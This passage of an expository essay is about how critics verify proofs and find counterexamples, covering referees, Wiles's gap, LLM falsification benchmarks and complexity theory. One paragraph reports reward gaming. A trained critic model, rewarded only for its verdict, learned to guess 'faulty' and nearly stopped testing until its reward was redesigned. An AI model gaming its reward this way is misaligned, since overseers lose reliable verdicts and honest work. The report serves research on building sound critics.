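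Even a critic who does need a proof has an easier job than the person who discovered the result. The critic is given the pattern in claim B, which Fermat had to notice before anyone could try to prove it. The rest of the writer's argument helps too. If the writer has already shown that m² + 1 is a multiple of p and then says "so p is a sum of two squares", the critic no longer has to think of the product m and needs only the idea of counting pairs.

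Suppose a proof takes ten moves, and at each point there are 20 plausible moves, one of them right. Someone who searches blindly for the whole proof faces 20¹⁰ sequences, about ten trillion. If the writer has stated the ten intermediate conclusions, even without reasons, the critic can tell after each move whether it has worked and needs at most 10 × 20 = 200 attempts. Mathematicians don't search blindly, and a real gap may take many moves to fill. But a chain of bare assertions can still be far easier to prove than its last line alone, provided no single assertion contains most of the difficulty.

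The hours that referees work are consistent with this argument. Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who worked for publishers. One of them said that refereeing is "almost as hard as writing your own paper if you do it well". On average, though, they estimated eight to ten hours a paper, which is much less than most papers take to write. Some had spent 50 hours, and one remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks.

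Readers save some of the time by skipping parts of a proof. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) describes two reading strategies, *zooming in* (going step by step and filling in details) and *zooming out* (reading for the outline). Greiffenhagen's interviewees do both, but they zoom in selectively. One opened a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from earlier attempts on the problem where the difficulty had to be. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and simply believed the second part because it was plausible. Greiffenhagen also observes that a referee repeats the reasoning of a proof but not the work of discovering it. His figures come from people's recollections and cover papers that included most of the reasoning, so they can't show how long a bare assertion takes to judge.

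### Proving the claim without checking the argument

The *substitution problem* is that a critic can confirm a claim with their own proof without checking the writer's argument, which could be wrong.

A critic can check the step "5 is prime, so 2⁵ − 1 is prime" by dividing 31 by 2, 3 and 5 and finding that none of them goes in exactly. The step is then sound, because its conclusion follows from ordinary arithmetic. But the principle behind it, that 2ᵖ − 1 is prime whenever p is prime, may still be false. If the writer later applies it to 11, the proof will wrongly treat 2047 as prime, and a critic who checked only 31 would not have foreseen the error.

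Referees sometimes substitute their own proof for the author's. One editor told Greiffenhagen that older referees tend to skip the printed proof of a lemma once they see how to prove it themselves. The editor preferred younger referees partly for that reason. Skipping the proof does no harm if the rest of the paper uses only the lemma's statement, but it can if the author later writes "by the same argument as in the lemma", because that step depends on an argument the referee hasn't read.

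The critic's proof may also use something that the writer's cannot. For example, someone checking a new proof of the two-square theorem cannot fill a gap by citing the theorem itself, because the proof would then be circular, even though the theorem is true. This mistake is easy to avoid when the critic would be citing the theorem by name, but harder when the critic relies on a textbook result whose own proof used the theorem several chapters earlier.

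How much this matters depends on why someone wants the verdict. An engineer who needs a formula can accept any correct proof of it. A teacher marking a student's work wants to know whether the student's own reasoning was right. A developer training a language model wants to know the same about the model's reasoning, because rewarding a lucky step also rewards the reasoning that led to it. Barkallah and colleagues required written reasoning from their grader, so a reviewer can at least see which part of the argument the grader supplied.

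Even the best journals can accept a faulty proof of a true result. While correcting the printer's proofs of a paper accepted by *Inventiones Mathematicae*, one interviewee found a serious mistake that the referee had missed. The interviewee withdrew the paper, and two years later someone else proved the result. A referee who had approved the paper because of independent evidence for the theorem would have approved a faulty proof, even though the theorem was true.

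When a writer supports a step only with "clearly", there is no written argument for the critic's proof to replace. The critic can prove that the step is sound, but that proof doesn't show whether the writer had a reason for it, and Fallis's classification of gaps depends on whether the writer had one.

### The gap in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

On 23 June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced in a lecture at Cambridge that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He had worked on an apparently different problem, about equations called elliptic curves. As Wiles explained in the published proof, Gerhard Frey had noticed in 1985 that a well-known conjecture about these curves should imply Fermat's theorem, and Kenneth Ribet proved in 1986 that it does. Wiles needed to prove the conjecture only for a class of curves called semistable.

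Wiles submitted a 200-page manuscript to *Inventiones Mathematicae*, and its editor divided it among six reviewers. According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*, one of them, Nick Katz of Princeton, spent two months checking every logical step of his section with a French colleague, Luc Illusie. Whenever they couldn't follow a line of reasoning, Katz emailed Wiles, who sent a fix. In late August, Wiles sent an explanation that did not satisfy them.

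The trouble was in Wiles's proof that a certain algebraic object, a Selmer group, was no larger than a particular size. He had extended a method of Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach, which uses a construction called an Euler system. His construction was incomplete, so the argument did not establish the bound, though nobody had shown that the bound was false. This case differs from a bare "clearly" because the manuscript contained an argument for the bound. The fault in that argument was hard to see, and Greiffenhagen notes that Katz had missed it when he attended a course of lectures Wiles gave on the proof.

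Katz could show that the step was unjustified without proving or refuting the bound. Wiles then had to find out whether the step could be repaired, and at first he underestimated how long that would take. In early December 1993 he announced that the calculation of the bound was "not yet complete as it stands" and said he expected to finish it in the near future. He was still working on it the following summer, by then with his former student Richard Taylor.

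On 19 September 1994, almost thirteen months after the explanation that had failed to satisfy Katz and Illusie, Wiles was trying to understand why the Euler system failed when he realised that an earlier approach he had given up could be made to work. He and Taylor proved the last missing step together, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared in 1995. It did not repair the argument that Katz had questioned.

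## Refuting a false claim with a counterexample

The claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n fails at n = 40, so no argument can prove it. By contrast, the bound in Wiles's proof was in doubt for over a year because nobody had either a complete argument for it or a counterexample.

A claim about every n is false if it fails for one n, so a single counterexample refutes it. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe refuting "for all x, P(x)" as finding a particular x* for which P(x*) is false. Their example is the claim that every continuous function is differentiable, or roughly that every unbroken curve has a definite slope at each point. The graph of |x| is an unbroken V with no definite slope at its corner, so the claim is false.

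The notes *Sixteen and Seventeen Consecutive Integers* (2009) contain a more tempting false claim. They first show that among any seven consecutive odd integers, at least one is not divisible by 3, 5, 7 or 11. The natural next lemma, that among any eight at least one is not divisible by 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13, is false. The eight odd numbers from 189,623 to 189,637 are multiples of 7, 5, 3, 11, 13, 3, 5 and 7, in that order. A reader can confirm this with eight short divisions, without knowing how anyone found the numbers.

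This method works when the claim is explicit, when it is general, and when a single case is cheap to check.

If a claim is not explicit, its author can reply that it was never meant to cover the counterexample. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, gave language models open conjectures from recent mathematics papers. Against one conjecture in number theory, a model offered the trivial group, which has only one element. Against another, a model offered a graph with a single vertex and labelled it a "literal counterexample". Some answers also listed amendments that would save the conjecture. Jenne and colleagues suspect that in at least some cases the amended version is what the conjecture's authors had intended. If so, the counterexample refutes the conjecture as written but may not refute the intended claim.

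A single counterexample doesn't refute a claim about most cases. The formula in claim A gives a prime for 86 of the 100 values of n below 100, so "n² + n + 41 is usually prime for n below 100" is true even though the formula fails at n = 40.

Even when a claim is explicit and general, a single proposed counterexample can be hard to check. Suppose someone proposed an even number N, beyond the 4 × 10¹⁸ that computers have searched, as a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. To confirm it directly, others would have to show that N − p is composite for every one of the more than 4 × 10¹⁶ primes p up to N/2. For some other claims, no amount of computing could confirm a counterexample. Many mathematicians believe that above every whole number there are two primes that differ by 2. A counterexample would be a number with no such pair above it, and confirming it would require a proof about infinitely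 many larger numbers.

### Who can show what

A critic and an author can disagree about a step in several ways, and the logical form of their claims determines what evidence they can offer.

| Statement | What it says | What would show it | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This general claim is false" | There is a case in which it fails | The case | The critic |
| "This step can be justified" | There is an argument from the context to the conclusion | The argument | The author |
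| "This step cannot be justified" | Every possible argument falls short | No single failed argument is enough | Usually nobody |

To say that a claim is false, or that a step can be justified, is to say that something exists, and a person who has it can show it to everyone else. To say that a step cannot be justified is to say something about all arguments, including those nobody has thought of. A critic who has found the mistake in a hundred attempts to prove Goldbach's conjecture has not shown that the next attempt will fail. (Complexity theorists study a similar asymmetry under the names NP and coNP.)

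Claim A is an exception because its conclusion is false. No valid argument leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so the counterexample 40 shows that every possible argument for claim A has a false premise or an invalid step. A critic can therefore reject all of them without reading any. This shortcut isn't available when the conclusion is true or undecided.

The burden of proof should therefore fall on the person who could produce the evidence. A critic who calls a general claim false should give a counterexample or otherwise prove that one exists. An author who says that a step follows should supply the argument. If a critic says only that the page contains no argument, pointing to where it is missing is enough. The critic should not have to prove that no argument could exist, unless they have claimed this.

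This rule determines who has to do the next piece of work, but not who is right, since Goldbach's conjecture may be true even if an author cannot justify it. Critics can also abuse the rule, because asking "why?" takes almost no effort and answering may take more, as Huang and Yang found with their checking model. Under a sensible version of the rule, the critic would be expected to say what makes a step doubtful, and the author could cite a standard result in reply.

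### When the conclusion is true but does not follow

The step "n is a multiple of 4, so n is a multiple of 8" is unsound even if n turns out to be 24. A critic can show this with n = 12, which is a multiple of 4 but not of 8. This is a *counter-model*, a case where the premises hold and the conclusion fails. It lets the critic reject the step without denying that 24 is a multiple of 8.

A counter-model must satisfy every assumption and earlier result in the context. If an earlier line had established that n is a multiple of 16, n = 12 would be ruled out and the step would be sound. A critic who overlooked that line would wrongly reject the step.

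Sometimes the critic can build a counter-model by running the writer's argument on a different example. One student exercise in Weber's experiment went straight from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n". With 4 in place of 3, the same reasoning would go from 6 × 6 = 4 × 9 to "4 divides 6", which is false. The student's conclusion is true, but the argument needs to use a fact about 3 that does not hold for 4, namely that 3 is prime.

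Li and colleagues automated a version of this test to make practice problems for language models. They took theorems that had computer-checked proofs and deleted one condition from each. For instance, the theorem behind the student's exercise is that if p is prime and p divides n², then p divides n. Without the condition that p is prime, p = 4 and n = 6 is a counterexample. Any counterexample to the shortened statement must violate the deleted condition, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. Li and colleagues gave their models partial credit for proving that a proposed example violated that condition. They produced 575,039 problems from 321,929 theorems. Some of the shortened statements may still be true, because a theorem can include an unnecessary condition.

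A counter-model can also show that a proof has a real gap, even when the conclusion looks obvious. In the first proposition of the *Elements*, Euclid assumes that two circles cross. Suppose the plane contains only points with rational coordinates, and the circles have radius 1 and centers (0, 0) and (1, 0). In the ordinary plane, they would cross at height √3/2 above the line through their centers. But √3/2 is irrational, so this plane has no point there and the circles do not meet. Euclid's five postulates all hold in this plane, so they cannot justify his assumption on their own.

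Finding a counter-model may take much longer than checking one. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other postulates. In 1868, Eugenio Beltrami described models of a geometry in which the parallel postulate fails but the others hold, which explained why nobody had succeeded.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that if a step written in first-order logic, the standard logical language for stating axioms, has no derivation, then it has a counter-model. But the counter-model may be an infinite structure that nobody can inspect case by case. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable from the usual axioms of arithmetic, then some strange number system obeys those axioms and contains an even "number", larger than every ordinary one, that is not a sum of two primes. Stanley Tennenbaum showed in 1959 that no computer program can carry out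 addition or multiplication in such a system. A critic would therefore need to prove that the system exists, and could not just point to that "number" and invite others to do the arithmetic, as with n = 12.

### Counterexamples that are hard to find

In 1919 George Pólya considered the statement that, for any whole number n above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three, and the number 1 has none. Of the numbers from 1 to 10, five have an odd number of prime factors and five have an even number. Pólya showed that the statement would imply the Riemann hypothesis. The statement became known as Pólya's conjecture, although he never asserted it.

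Brian Haselgrove disproved Pólya's conjecture in 1958 by proving that a counterexample had to exist. He estimated its size at around 10³⁶¹ but did not produce one, so a reader who wanted to be sure had to check his whole argument, as with any other proof. Two years later R. Sherman Lehman found a far smaller counterexample, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka identified the smallest, 906,150,257. A critic who tested every number up to 900 million would therefore have found no exception. Confirming Tanaka's number still requires counting the prime factors of more than 900 million numbers, which is routine for a computer but infeasible by hand.

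Some counterexamples lie far beyond any direct search. Consider the claim that n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 never share a factor larger than 1, for any whole number n above 0. Vardi and Wagon, in *A010034*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), give the smallest exception:

n = 8424432925592889329288197322308900672459420460792433

This number has 52 digits. A computer that had tested a billion values a second since the Big Bang would have reached only about 4 × 10²⁶. But a computer can check the exception in a fraction of a second, because it only has to find the common factor of two numbers of about 883 digits each.

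The counterexample can be found with algebra. If a number divides both n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9, it also divides a fixed number called the *resultant*, obtained by combining the two expressions to eliminate n. Here the resultant is a 52-digit prime, so it is the only possible common factor other than 1. A short program in the OEIS entry works out which remainder n must leave when divided by that prime. A critic who knows this method can refute the claim quickly, but would never reach a counterexample by trying values of n in order.

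The wording of the claim does not show how hard it is to refute. According to OEIS's *A255859*, the same claim with exponent 18 instead of 17 fails at n = 30. With exponent 16 it fails at n = 1, where the two numbers are 10 and 65,545, both multiples of 5.

A false existence claim cannot be refuted with a counterexample. "Clearly, some positive cube is the sum of two positive cubes" is false, but showing that 8, 27 and 64 are not such sums rules out only three of infinitely many cubes. Refuting the claim means proving that no cube works, as Euler set out to do in the eighteenth century. Similarly, refuting "clearly, some even number above 2 is not a sum of two primes" would require proving Goldbach's conjecture. The burden of proof is easier to assign for existence claims, because the critic can ask the writer for an example.

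### How well language models find counterexamples

Programming contests are a convenient place to test this skill. A correct program gives a right answer for every permitted input, within the limits on time and memory. A counterexample to the claim that a program is correct is a permitted input on which it fails. Contest organisers can check a proposed counterexample automatically, because they have a program that tests whether an input is permitted and a trusted solution to compare against.

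Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, collected 324 wrong programs from such contests and asked models to find inputs on which they fail. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, succeeded on fewer than 9%, even when it could run code. Sinha and colleagues estimated from its contest rating that it could solve up to about 48% of the same problems from scratch. The comparison is rough because the 48% is an estimate, but the model seems to have been much better at writing a correct program than at finding the flaw in somebody else's, though one might expect finding a flaw to be easier.

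In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test using programs from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese programming site where users can look for inputs that break each other's accepted programs. Their easy set had 479 programs that failed the site's standard tests. Their hard set had programs that passed all of those tests but broke on an input another user found later. With one attempt per program, every model broke fewer than 60% of the easy set and fewer than half of the hard set. Repeated attempts raised success above 90% but took considerable computing. On a random sample of 100 hard programs, Xu and colleagues let one model, GPT-OSS-120B, try up to 20,000 times.

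With many attempts, GPT-OSS-120B also found failing inputs for more than 10% of 5,060 programs that had passed every existing test and had no known fault. Xu and colleagues had favoured problems where users had often found faults before, so the rate among all accepted programs is probably lower.

Newer models have done much better on a single attempt. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, reran the hard set, which has 1,046 programs, and found that GPT-5.5 broke 77.0% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.1%. They also built a test that included correct programs, using problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. These are the results on its harder problems:

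| Model | Faulty programs broken | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.6% | 67.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8 thus rejected nearly a third of the correct programs. When a critic has to name an input on which a program fails, others can expose a false alarm by running the program on that input. Wrongly accepting a faulty program is harder to catch because, as Deng and colleagues point out, failing to find a counterexample cannot establish that a program works, even though finding one can establish that it fails.

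Deng and colleagues had to allow for this when they trained a smaller critic, Arbiter. At first they rewarded it only for the right verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could do well by guessing "faulty", and its use of testing tools fell from 4.9 calls per program to less than one. On a separate set of programs, its verdicts stayed only 56% to 58% accurate. They then gave three quarters of the reward on a faulty program only for an input that broke it. The finished critic broke 62.7% of the faulty programs, against 40.6% for the same model with the same tools before training. For a correct program, they had nothing comparable to reward, so they gave the full reward for agreeing with the official tests.

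A critic that correctly explains a fault in a program may still fail to find an input that triggers it. Deng and colleagues had three competitive programmers read 400 of Arbiter's explanations. When the explanation was correct, Arbiter's input broke the program 71.6% of the time. The input also broke the program 10.3% of the time when the explanation was wrong or empty, so a critic can trigger a fault that it hasn't correctly explained.

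Mathematical claims seldom come with a trusted solution to compare against. Li and colleagues required a model to propose a counterexample and prove in Lean that it works. On 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples, their trained system solved 222 with one attempt per problem and 302 with nine. The best of the other systems they tried solved 127 with one attempt and 224 with nine. They also tested their system on 3,000 suspect steps from machine-written proofs, and it refuted 213 of them in one attempt. These figures probably understate how often the models found a valid counterexample, since a model could find one and fail to write the formal proof. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their test problems contain errors.

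Jenne and colleagues tried stronger models on claims whose truth was not known in advance. They drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and gave OpenAI models up to three attempts at each. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and found neither for the other 75. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed these answers and passed 84% of them, but no experts checked them. About 60% of the counterexamples that came from the first two attempts and passed review were objects that would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try.

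## Complexity theory: verification when the certificate is missing

A critic who receives a written proof or a proposed counterexample has something definite to check. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, define this kind of help precisely, so they can ask what a critic loses when it is missing.

Complexity theorists work mostly with *decision problems*, which are families of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this number prime?", with one question for each number. The class *P* contains every decision problem that some algorithm solves in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If the steps grow with the square of the length, a question ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many steps. Exponential growth is faster. If the steps double with every extra symbol, ten extra symbols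 multiply them by 1,024. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "fast".

The class *NP* contains the decision problems where every yes answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of someone at Meta who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Given a list of 300 names, they would only have to look up 44,850 pairs. Without a list, they would have to search more than 10²²⁰⁰ possible groups, assuming Facebook has three billion users, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them all.

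The list of names is the certificate. In general, an NP problem comes with a *verifier*, a polynomial-time procedure that reads the question and a proposed certificate. The verifier accepts at least one certificate of reasonable length if the answer is yes, and none if the answer is no. Bellare and Goldwasser (1992), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, describe this as a conversation in which a prover sends the verifier a single message and the verifier accepts or rejects. It doesn't matter how the prover found the message or how long that took.

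The class *coNP* contains the problems where every no answer has such a certificate. One example is "Is Facebook free of groups of 300 mutual friends?", because a list of 300 mutual friends proves that the answer is no, just as a counterexample refutes a general claim. If there is no such group, nobody knows a type of short certificate that would always prove it, and most theorists believe that NP and coNP are different.

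Now suppose the employee reports, "Clearly, there is such a group," and names nobody. The manager cannot run the verifier without a list of members. The word "clearly" doesn't help, because the employee could write it whether or not the group exists. To accept the report only when it is true, the manager has to answer the original question from the friendship data alone. A method that did this correctly for every network and group size would be an algorithm for the decision problem.

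That simple argument shows how hard the manager's job is. The group-finding problem is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Tens of thousands of problems have this property, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. If P and NP are different, as most theorists believe, no polynomial-time method can correctly judge every claim that a group exists when no list is given, although checking a list is easy.

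### Asking whether a short proof exists

A formal proof is a certificate too, since a machine can check it line by line. The matching decision problem is whether a given statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols. The time allowed grows with n, so the verifier can read the whole proof, and the problem is in NP.

The n symbols have to include everything that an ordinary proof leaves out, so writing "clearly" in place of a step doesn't reduce the count. Gottlob Frege complained in 1893 that a writer can easily make a proof look short by skipping links in the chain of inference. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021), a lecture on this problem, opens with Frege's remark.

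Gödel (1956), in the letter *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, asked how many steps the best possible machine would need to answer this question for the hardest statements. If the number grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace all of the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions except formulating the axioms. The mathematician would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought would be pointless. Gödel considered such slow growth entirely possible. The letter came to light around 1989, and Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, writes that it can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP question.

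Buss (1995) proved in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* that the problem is NP-complete even for propositional logic, which deals only with combinations of "and", "or" and "not". If a machine as fast as the one Gödel imagined existed, P would therefore equal NP.

For first-order logic, which also has "for all" and "there is", a small example shows why the problem is so hard. Consider this formula, in which x, y and z can each be true or false:

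(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

An *assignment* gives each variable a value, and the formula is *satisfiable* if some assignment makes it true. Deciding whether formulas like this are satisfiable is one of the standard NP-complete problems. Now turn the formula into a statement for somebody to prove:

*If a is red and b is not red, then there are x, y and z such that (x is red or y is red) and (x is not red or z is red) and (y is not red or z is not red).*

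Proving the statement means choosing a or b for each of x, y and z and checking the three brackets. A satisfying assignment gives the choices, with a for "true" and b for "false". If the formula had no satisfying assignment, the statement would be false whenever a is red and b is not, so it would have no proof. The same translation works for a formula with a thousand variables, and the resulting proof, if there is one, is not much longer than the formula. A writer who says "clearly, there are such x, y and z" has left out the choices that make up the certificate.

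Nobody has proved that deciding whether a claim has a proof of n symbols must take long. Gödel claimed that the number of steps grows at least in proportion to n, and Buss proved it. Reading a proof of n symbols already takes about n steps, so Buss's result does not rule out that deciding whether a proof exists takes little longer than reading one.

In his 2021 lecture, Buss argues against that possibility from experience. He claims that discovering mathematics is inherently hard for people and machines, even working together, and that some of the difficulty comes from deciding whether a proof of moderate length exists. If so, no machine can reliably decide this quickly. The conclusion follows, but someone who shared Gödel's optimism would reject the first premise and say that mathematics is hard only because nobody has found the right algorithm.

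If there is no limit on the length of a proof, no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has one. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this independently in 1936. A program can check every text in order of length, and it will find a proof if there is one. If there isn't, the program runs forever, and no one can tell from the search alone when to stop it.

*On the complexity of Gödel's proof predicate* notes that no computable rule can give an upper limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof. If such a rule existed, one could find out whether any given statement has a proof by checking every text up to that length. Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for all statements. A critic therefore can't have a general formula for how long to keep looking for a missing argument.

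The limit also has to count symbols rather than lines. Buss (1991), in *The undecidability of k-provability*, showed that with a limit on lines, the question becomes undecidable in the sequent calculus, a standard proof system, because a single line can be any length. A grader who asked only whether some five-line argument could fill a gap might, in principle, be asking a question that no algorithm can answer in general.

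### Using a reliable critic to write the missing proof

Enough yes-or-no answers from a critic can be turned into the missing argument, even though a critic who only answers yes or no seems to reveal much less than one who produces the argument.

We can find a satisfying assignment even if a critic only tells us, always correctly, whether a formula is satisfiable. For the earlier formula about x, y and z, four questions to the critic are enough.

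| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does any assignment satisfy the formula? | Yes | There is something to find |
| Does one do so with x true? | Yes | Make x true |
| Does one do so with x and y both true? | No | Make y false |
| Does one do so with x true, y false and z true? | Yes | Make z true |

The third answer is no because z would have to be true to satisfy the second bracket and false to satisfy the third. The questioner ends up with x true, y false and z true, and can confirm without the critic's help that all three brackets hold.

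This method is a *search-to-decision reduction*. The *search problem* is to find a certificate, whereas the decision problem is to say whether one exists. With m variables, the method takes m + 1 questions, although there are 2ᵐ possible assignments. For 40 variables that is 41 questions in place of about a trillion assignments. (This formula is easier than most because each bracket contains only two entries, and a quick algorithm decides all formulas of that kind. The problem becomes NP-complete once brackets can have three.)

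The same method can write a missing proof. Suppose a critic can say, for any gap, any limit n and any beginning, whether some text of at most n symbols with that beginning fills the gap. The questioner first asks whether any text of at most n symbols fills the gap. If so, the questioner tries each symbol of the alphabet as the first one until the critic says yes, writes it down, and finds the second symbol the same way. The questioner continues until a proof-checking program confirms that the text is complete.

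If the alphabet has 100 symbols and the missing proof is 1,000 symbols long, this takes at most about 100,000 questions. Trying every text of that length would take 10²⁰⁰⁰ attempts. The questioner needs no mathematical ideas, and the critic never has to explain anything.

So a critic who always answers questions of this kind correctly can also find a text that fills the gap whenever one exists. Conversely, a prover who can always find such a text can tell whether one exists. Either ability provides the other with at most a polynomial amount of extra work. A critic who could judge every mathematical statement correctly could also find the text, since "some text of at most n symbols with this beginning fills the gap" is itself a mathematical statement.

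The result is about a critic who handles a whole family of claims. A critic who knows that claim B is true, because Fermat's two-square theorem is famous, may have no idea what the first symbol of a proof should be. Complexity theorists also can't classify a single yes-or-no question as hard, because a program that just prints the right answer solves it. For Goldbach's conjecture, either a program that prints "true" or one that prints "false" is immediately correct, though nobody knows which.

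The critic's perfect accuracy also matters. Suppose a formula has 1,000 variables, and a critic answers each question correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all 1,001 answers are right is about one in 23,000. A questioner could do better by repeating questions or going back after a failure, but only if repetition corrects the kind of mistakes the critic makes. A good critic who sometimes errs may therefore be a poor prover.

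### How the cost grows with the size of the gap

Most gaps leave out only part of a proof. One way to measure a gap is to count the yes-or-no choices, or *bits*, that the critic has to recover. If k bits are missing, there are 2ᵏ ways to fill them in, so a critic who can check each way needs at most 2ᵏ trials. The times in this table assume a computer that runs a billion trials a second.

| Missing bits | Trials, at most | Time |
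|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 18 minutes |
| 80 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 38 million years |

A verifier can do without a very short certificate by trying every possible one. If the certificate's length grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length, the number of trials is polynomial, so the problem is in P.

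Intermediate conclusions help here for the same reason they did in the earlier ten-move proof. If they split forty missing bits into four gaps of ten, the critic needs at most 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 trials instead of about a trillion.

The number of missing bits depends on the reader. An expert who recognises a problem and knows eight methods that might work needs only three bits to choose among them. Someone who doesn't know those methods has to invent one, and counting bits gives little idea of how long that will take.

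Gödel similarly wrote that a machine as fast as he imagined would reduce N trials to about log N steps, or (log N)². With 40 missing bits, N is about a trillion and its base-2 logarithm is 40. He noted that savings this large occur in other finite problems and gave an example from number theory.

The figure 2ᵏ is only an upper limit. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit on how far algorithms can improve on it, called the *exponential time hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, there is a fixed number δ above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with at most three entries in each bracket, needs at least about 2 to the power δm steps on some formulas with m variables. Better algorithms could still reduce the exponent, but the number of steps would grow exponentially.

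On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes OpenAI's algorithm as one that counts all the satisfying assignments of such formulas in less than exponential time. OpenAI checked its proof in Lean. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are leading an independent review and have warned against treating their participation as certification. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported that the experts had not given a verdict by 7 November.

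Even if the proofs are right, they don't help a critic with a 40-bit gap. Voss (2026) writes in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every assignment only when a formula has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, and nobody could write such a formula down. The result also doesn't settle whether P equals NP, since a running time can be less than exponential and still much more than polynomial.

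### True claims whose proofs are long or hard to find

A critic who asks an author for a missing argument assumes that the author, if right, can write it down. Complexity theorists doubt that this is always true, even in propositional logic.

A *tautology* is a formula that is true under every assignment, such as "x or not x". You can show that a formula is not a tautology by giving one assignment that makes it false, which is quick to check. A table of all assignments can prove that a formula is a tautology, but for 40 variables the table has over a trillion rows. A different proof may be much shorter. The question is whether some proof system has a short proof for every tautology.

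Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, defined proof systems broadly enough to include those not yet invented. A proof system is any way of reading texts as proofs in which a computer can determine in polynomial time what each text proves, every tautology has a proof, and nothing else does. They showed that some proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies if and only if NP = coNP.

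If every tautology has a short proof, that proof is a certificate, so the problem of recognising tautologies is in NP. Every problem in coNP translates into that one, so all of coNP is in NP, and the two classes are the same. Conversely, if NP = coNP, every tautology has a short certificate of some kind, and one can define those certificates to be the proofs.

Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional system has short proofs for all tautologies. If NP and coNP are different, no system of any kind does. Some true claims would then have no proof short enough for the author to give the critic, although every false claim of the same kind has a short refutation. When a true claim has no short proof, the rule that whoever makes a claim should supply the evidence would work against its author.

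How long a proof must be also depends on what the writer may use. *Resolution* is a simple proof system in which one shows that a formula is unsatisfiable by deriving a contradiction from its brackets. Its only rule is that from (A or x) and (B or not x) one may infer (A or B). The third answer in the table of questions, that x and y cannot both be true, has a three-step proof in this system:

1. From x and (not x or z), infer z.
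2. From y and (not y or not z), infer not z.
3. From z and not z, infer a contradiction.

It is obvious that n + 1 pigeons can't occupy n holes without sharing, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that Resolution proofs of this pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with n. Cook and Reckhow had already used the principle to illustrate a stronger system, in which the writer can introduce abbreviations and the proofs stay short. The same gap can be enormous with one set of methods and small with another, so a critic needs to know which methods the context allows.

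Sometimes a short proof exists but is hard to find. The NP-complete problem about proofs of at most n symbols sets an exact limit on length, but loosening that limit does not necessarily make the search easy. Atserias and Müller (2019) showed in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that finding a Resolution proof at most polynomially longer than the shortest one is *NP-hard*, which means at least as hard as every problem in NP.

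"Automating Resolution Is NP-Hard" starts with a formula F and builds a second formula encoding the statement that F has a Resolution proof of unsatisfiability within a certain length. If F is satisfiable, no such proof exists, and a satisfying assignment leads to a short Resolution refutation of the encoded statement. If F is unsatisfiable, the encoded statement has no short refutation. Anyone who could always find a refutation nearly as short as possible could therefore tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones, which is an NP-complete problem.

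Unless P = NP, no algorithm finds Resolution proofs in time polynomial in the length of the formula and of its shortest proof. Even if a trustworthy author promised that a gap could be filled in one page, the critic might still face a long search. However, Resolution is a weak system, and mathematicians don't write in it. Theorists have similar results for systems closer to ordinary reasoning, but these rest on stronger assumptions, such as that no efficient algorithm can factor large numbers.

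### Problems where judging may be easier than finding

The method of recovering a certificate through yes-or-no questions works for every NP-complete problem. The questioner asks whether some certificate has a given beginning. This is an NP question, so the questioner can translate it into an instance of the original problem, which the critic can answer. The method also works for proofs, because deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete.

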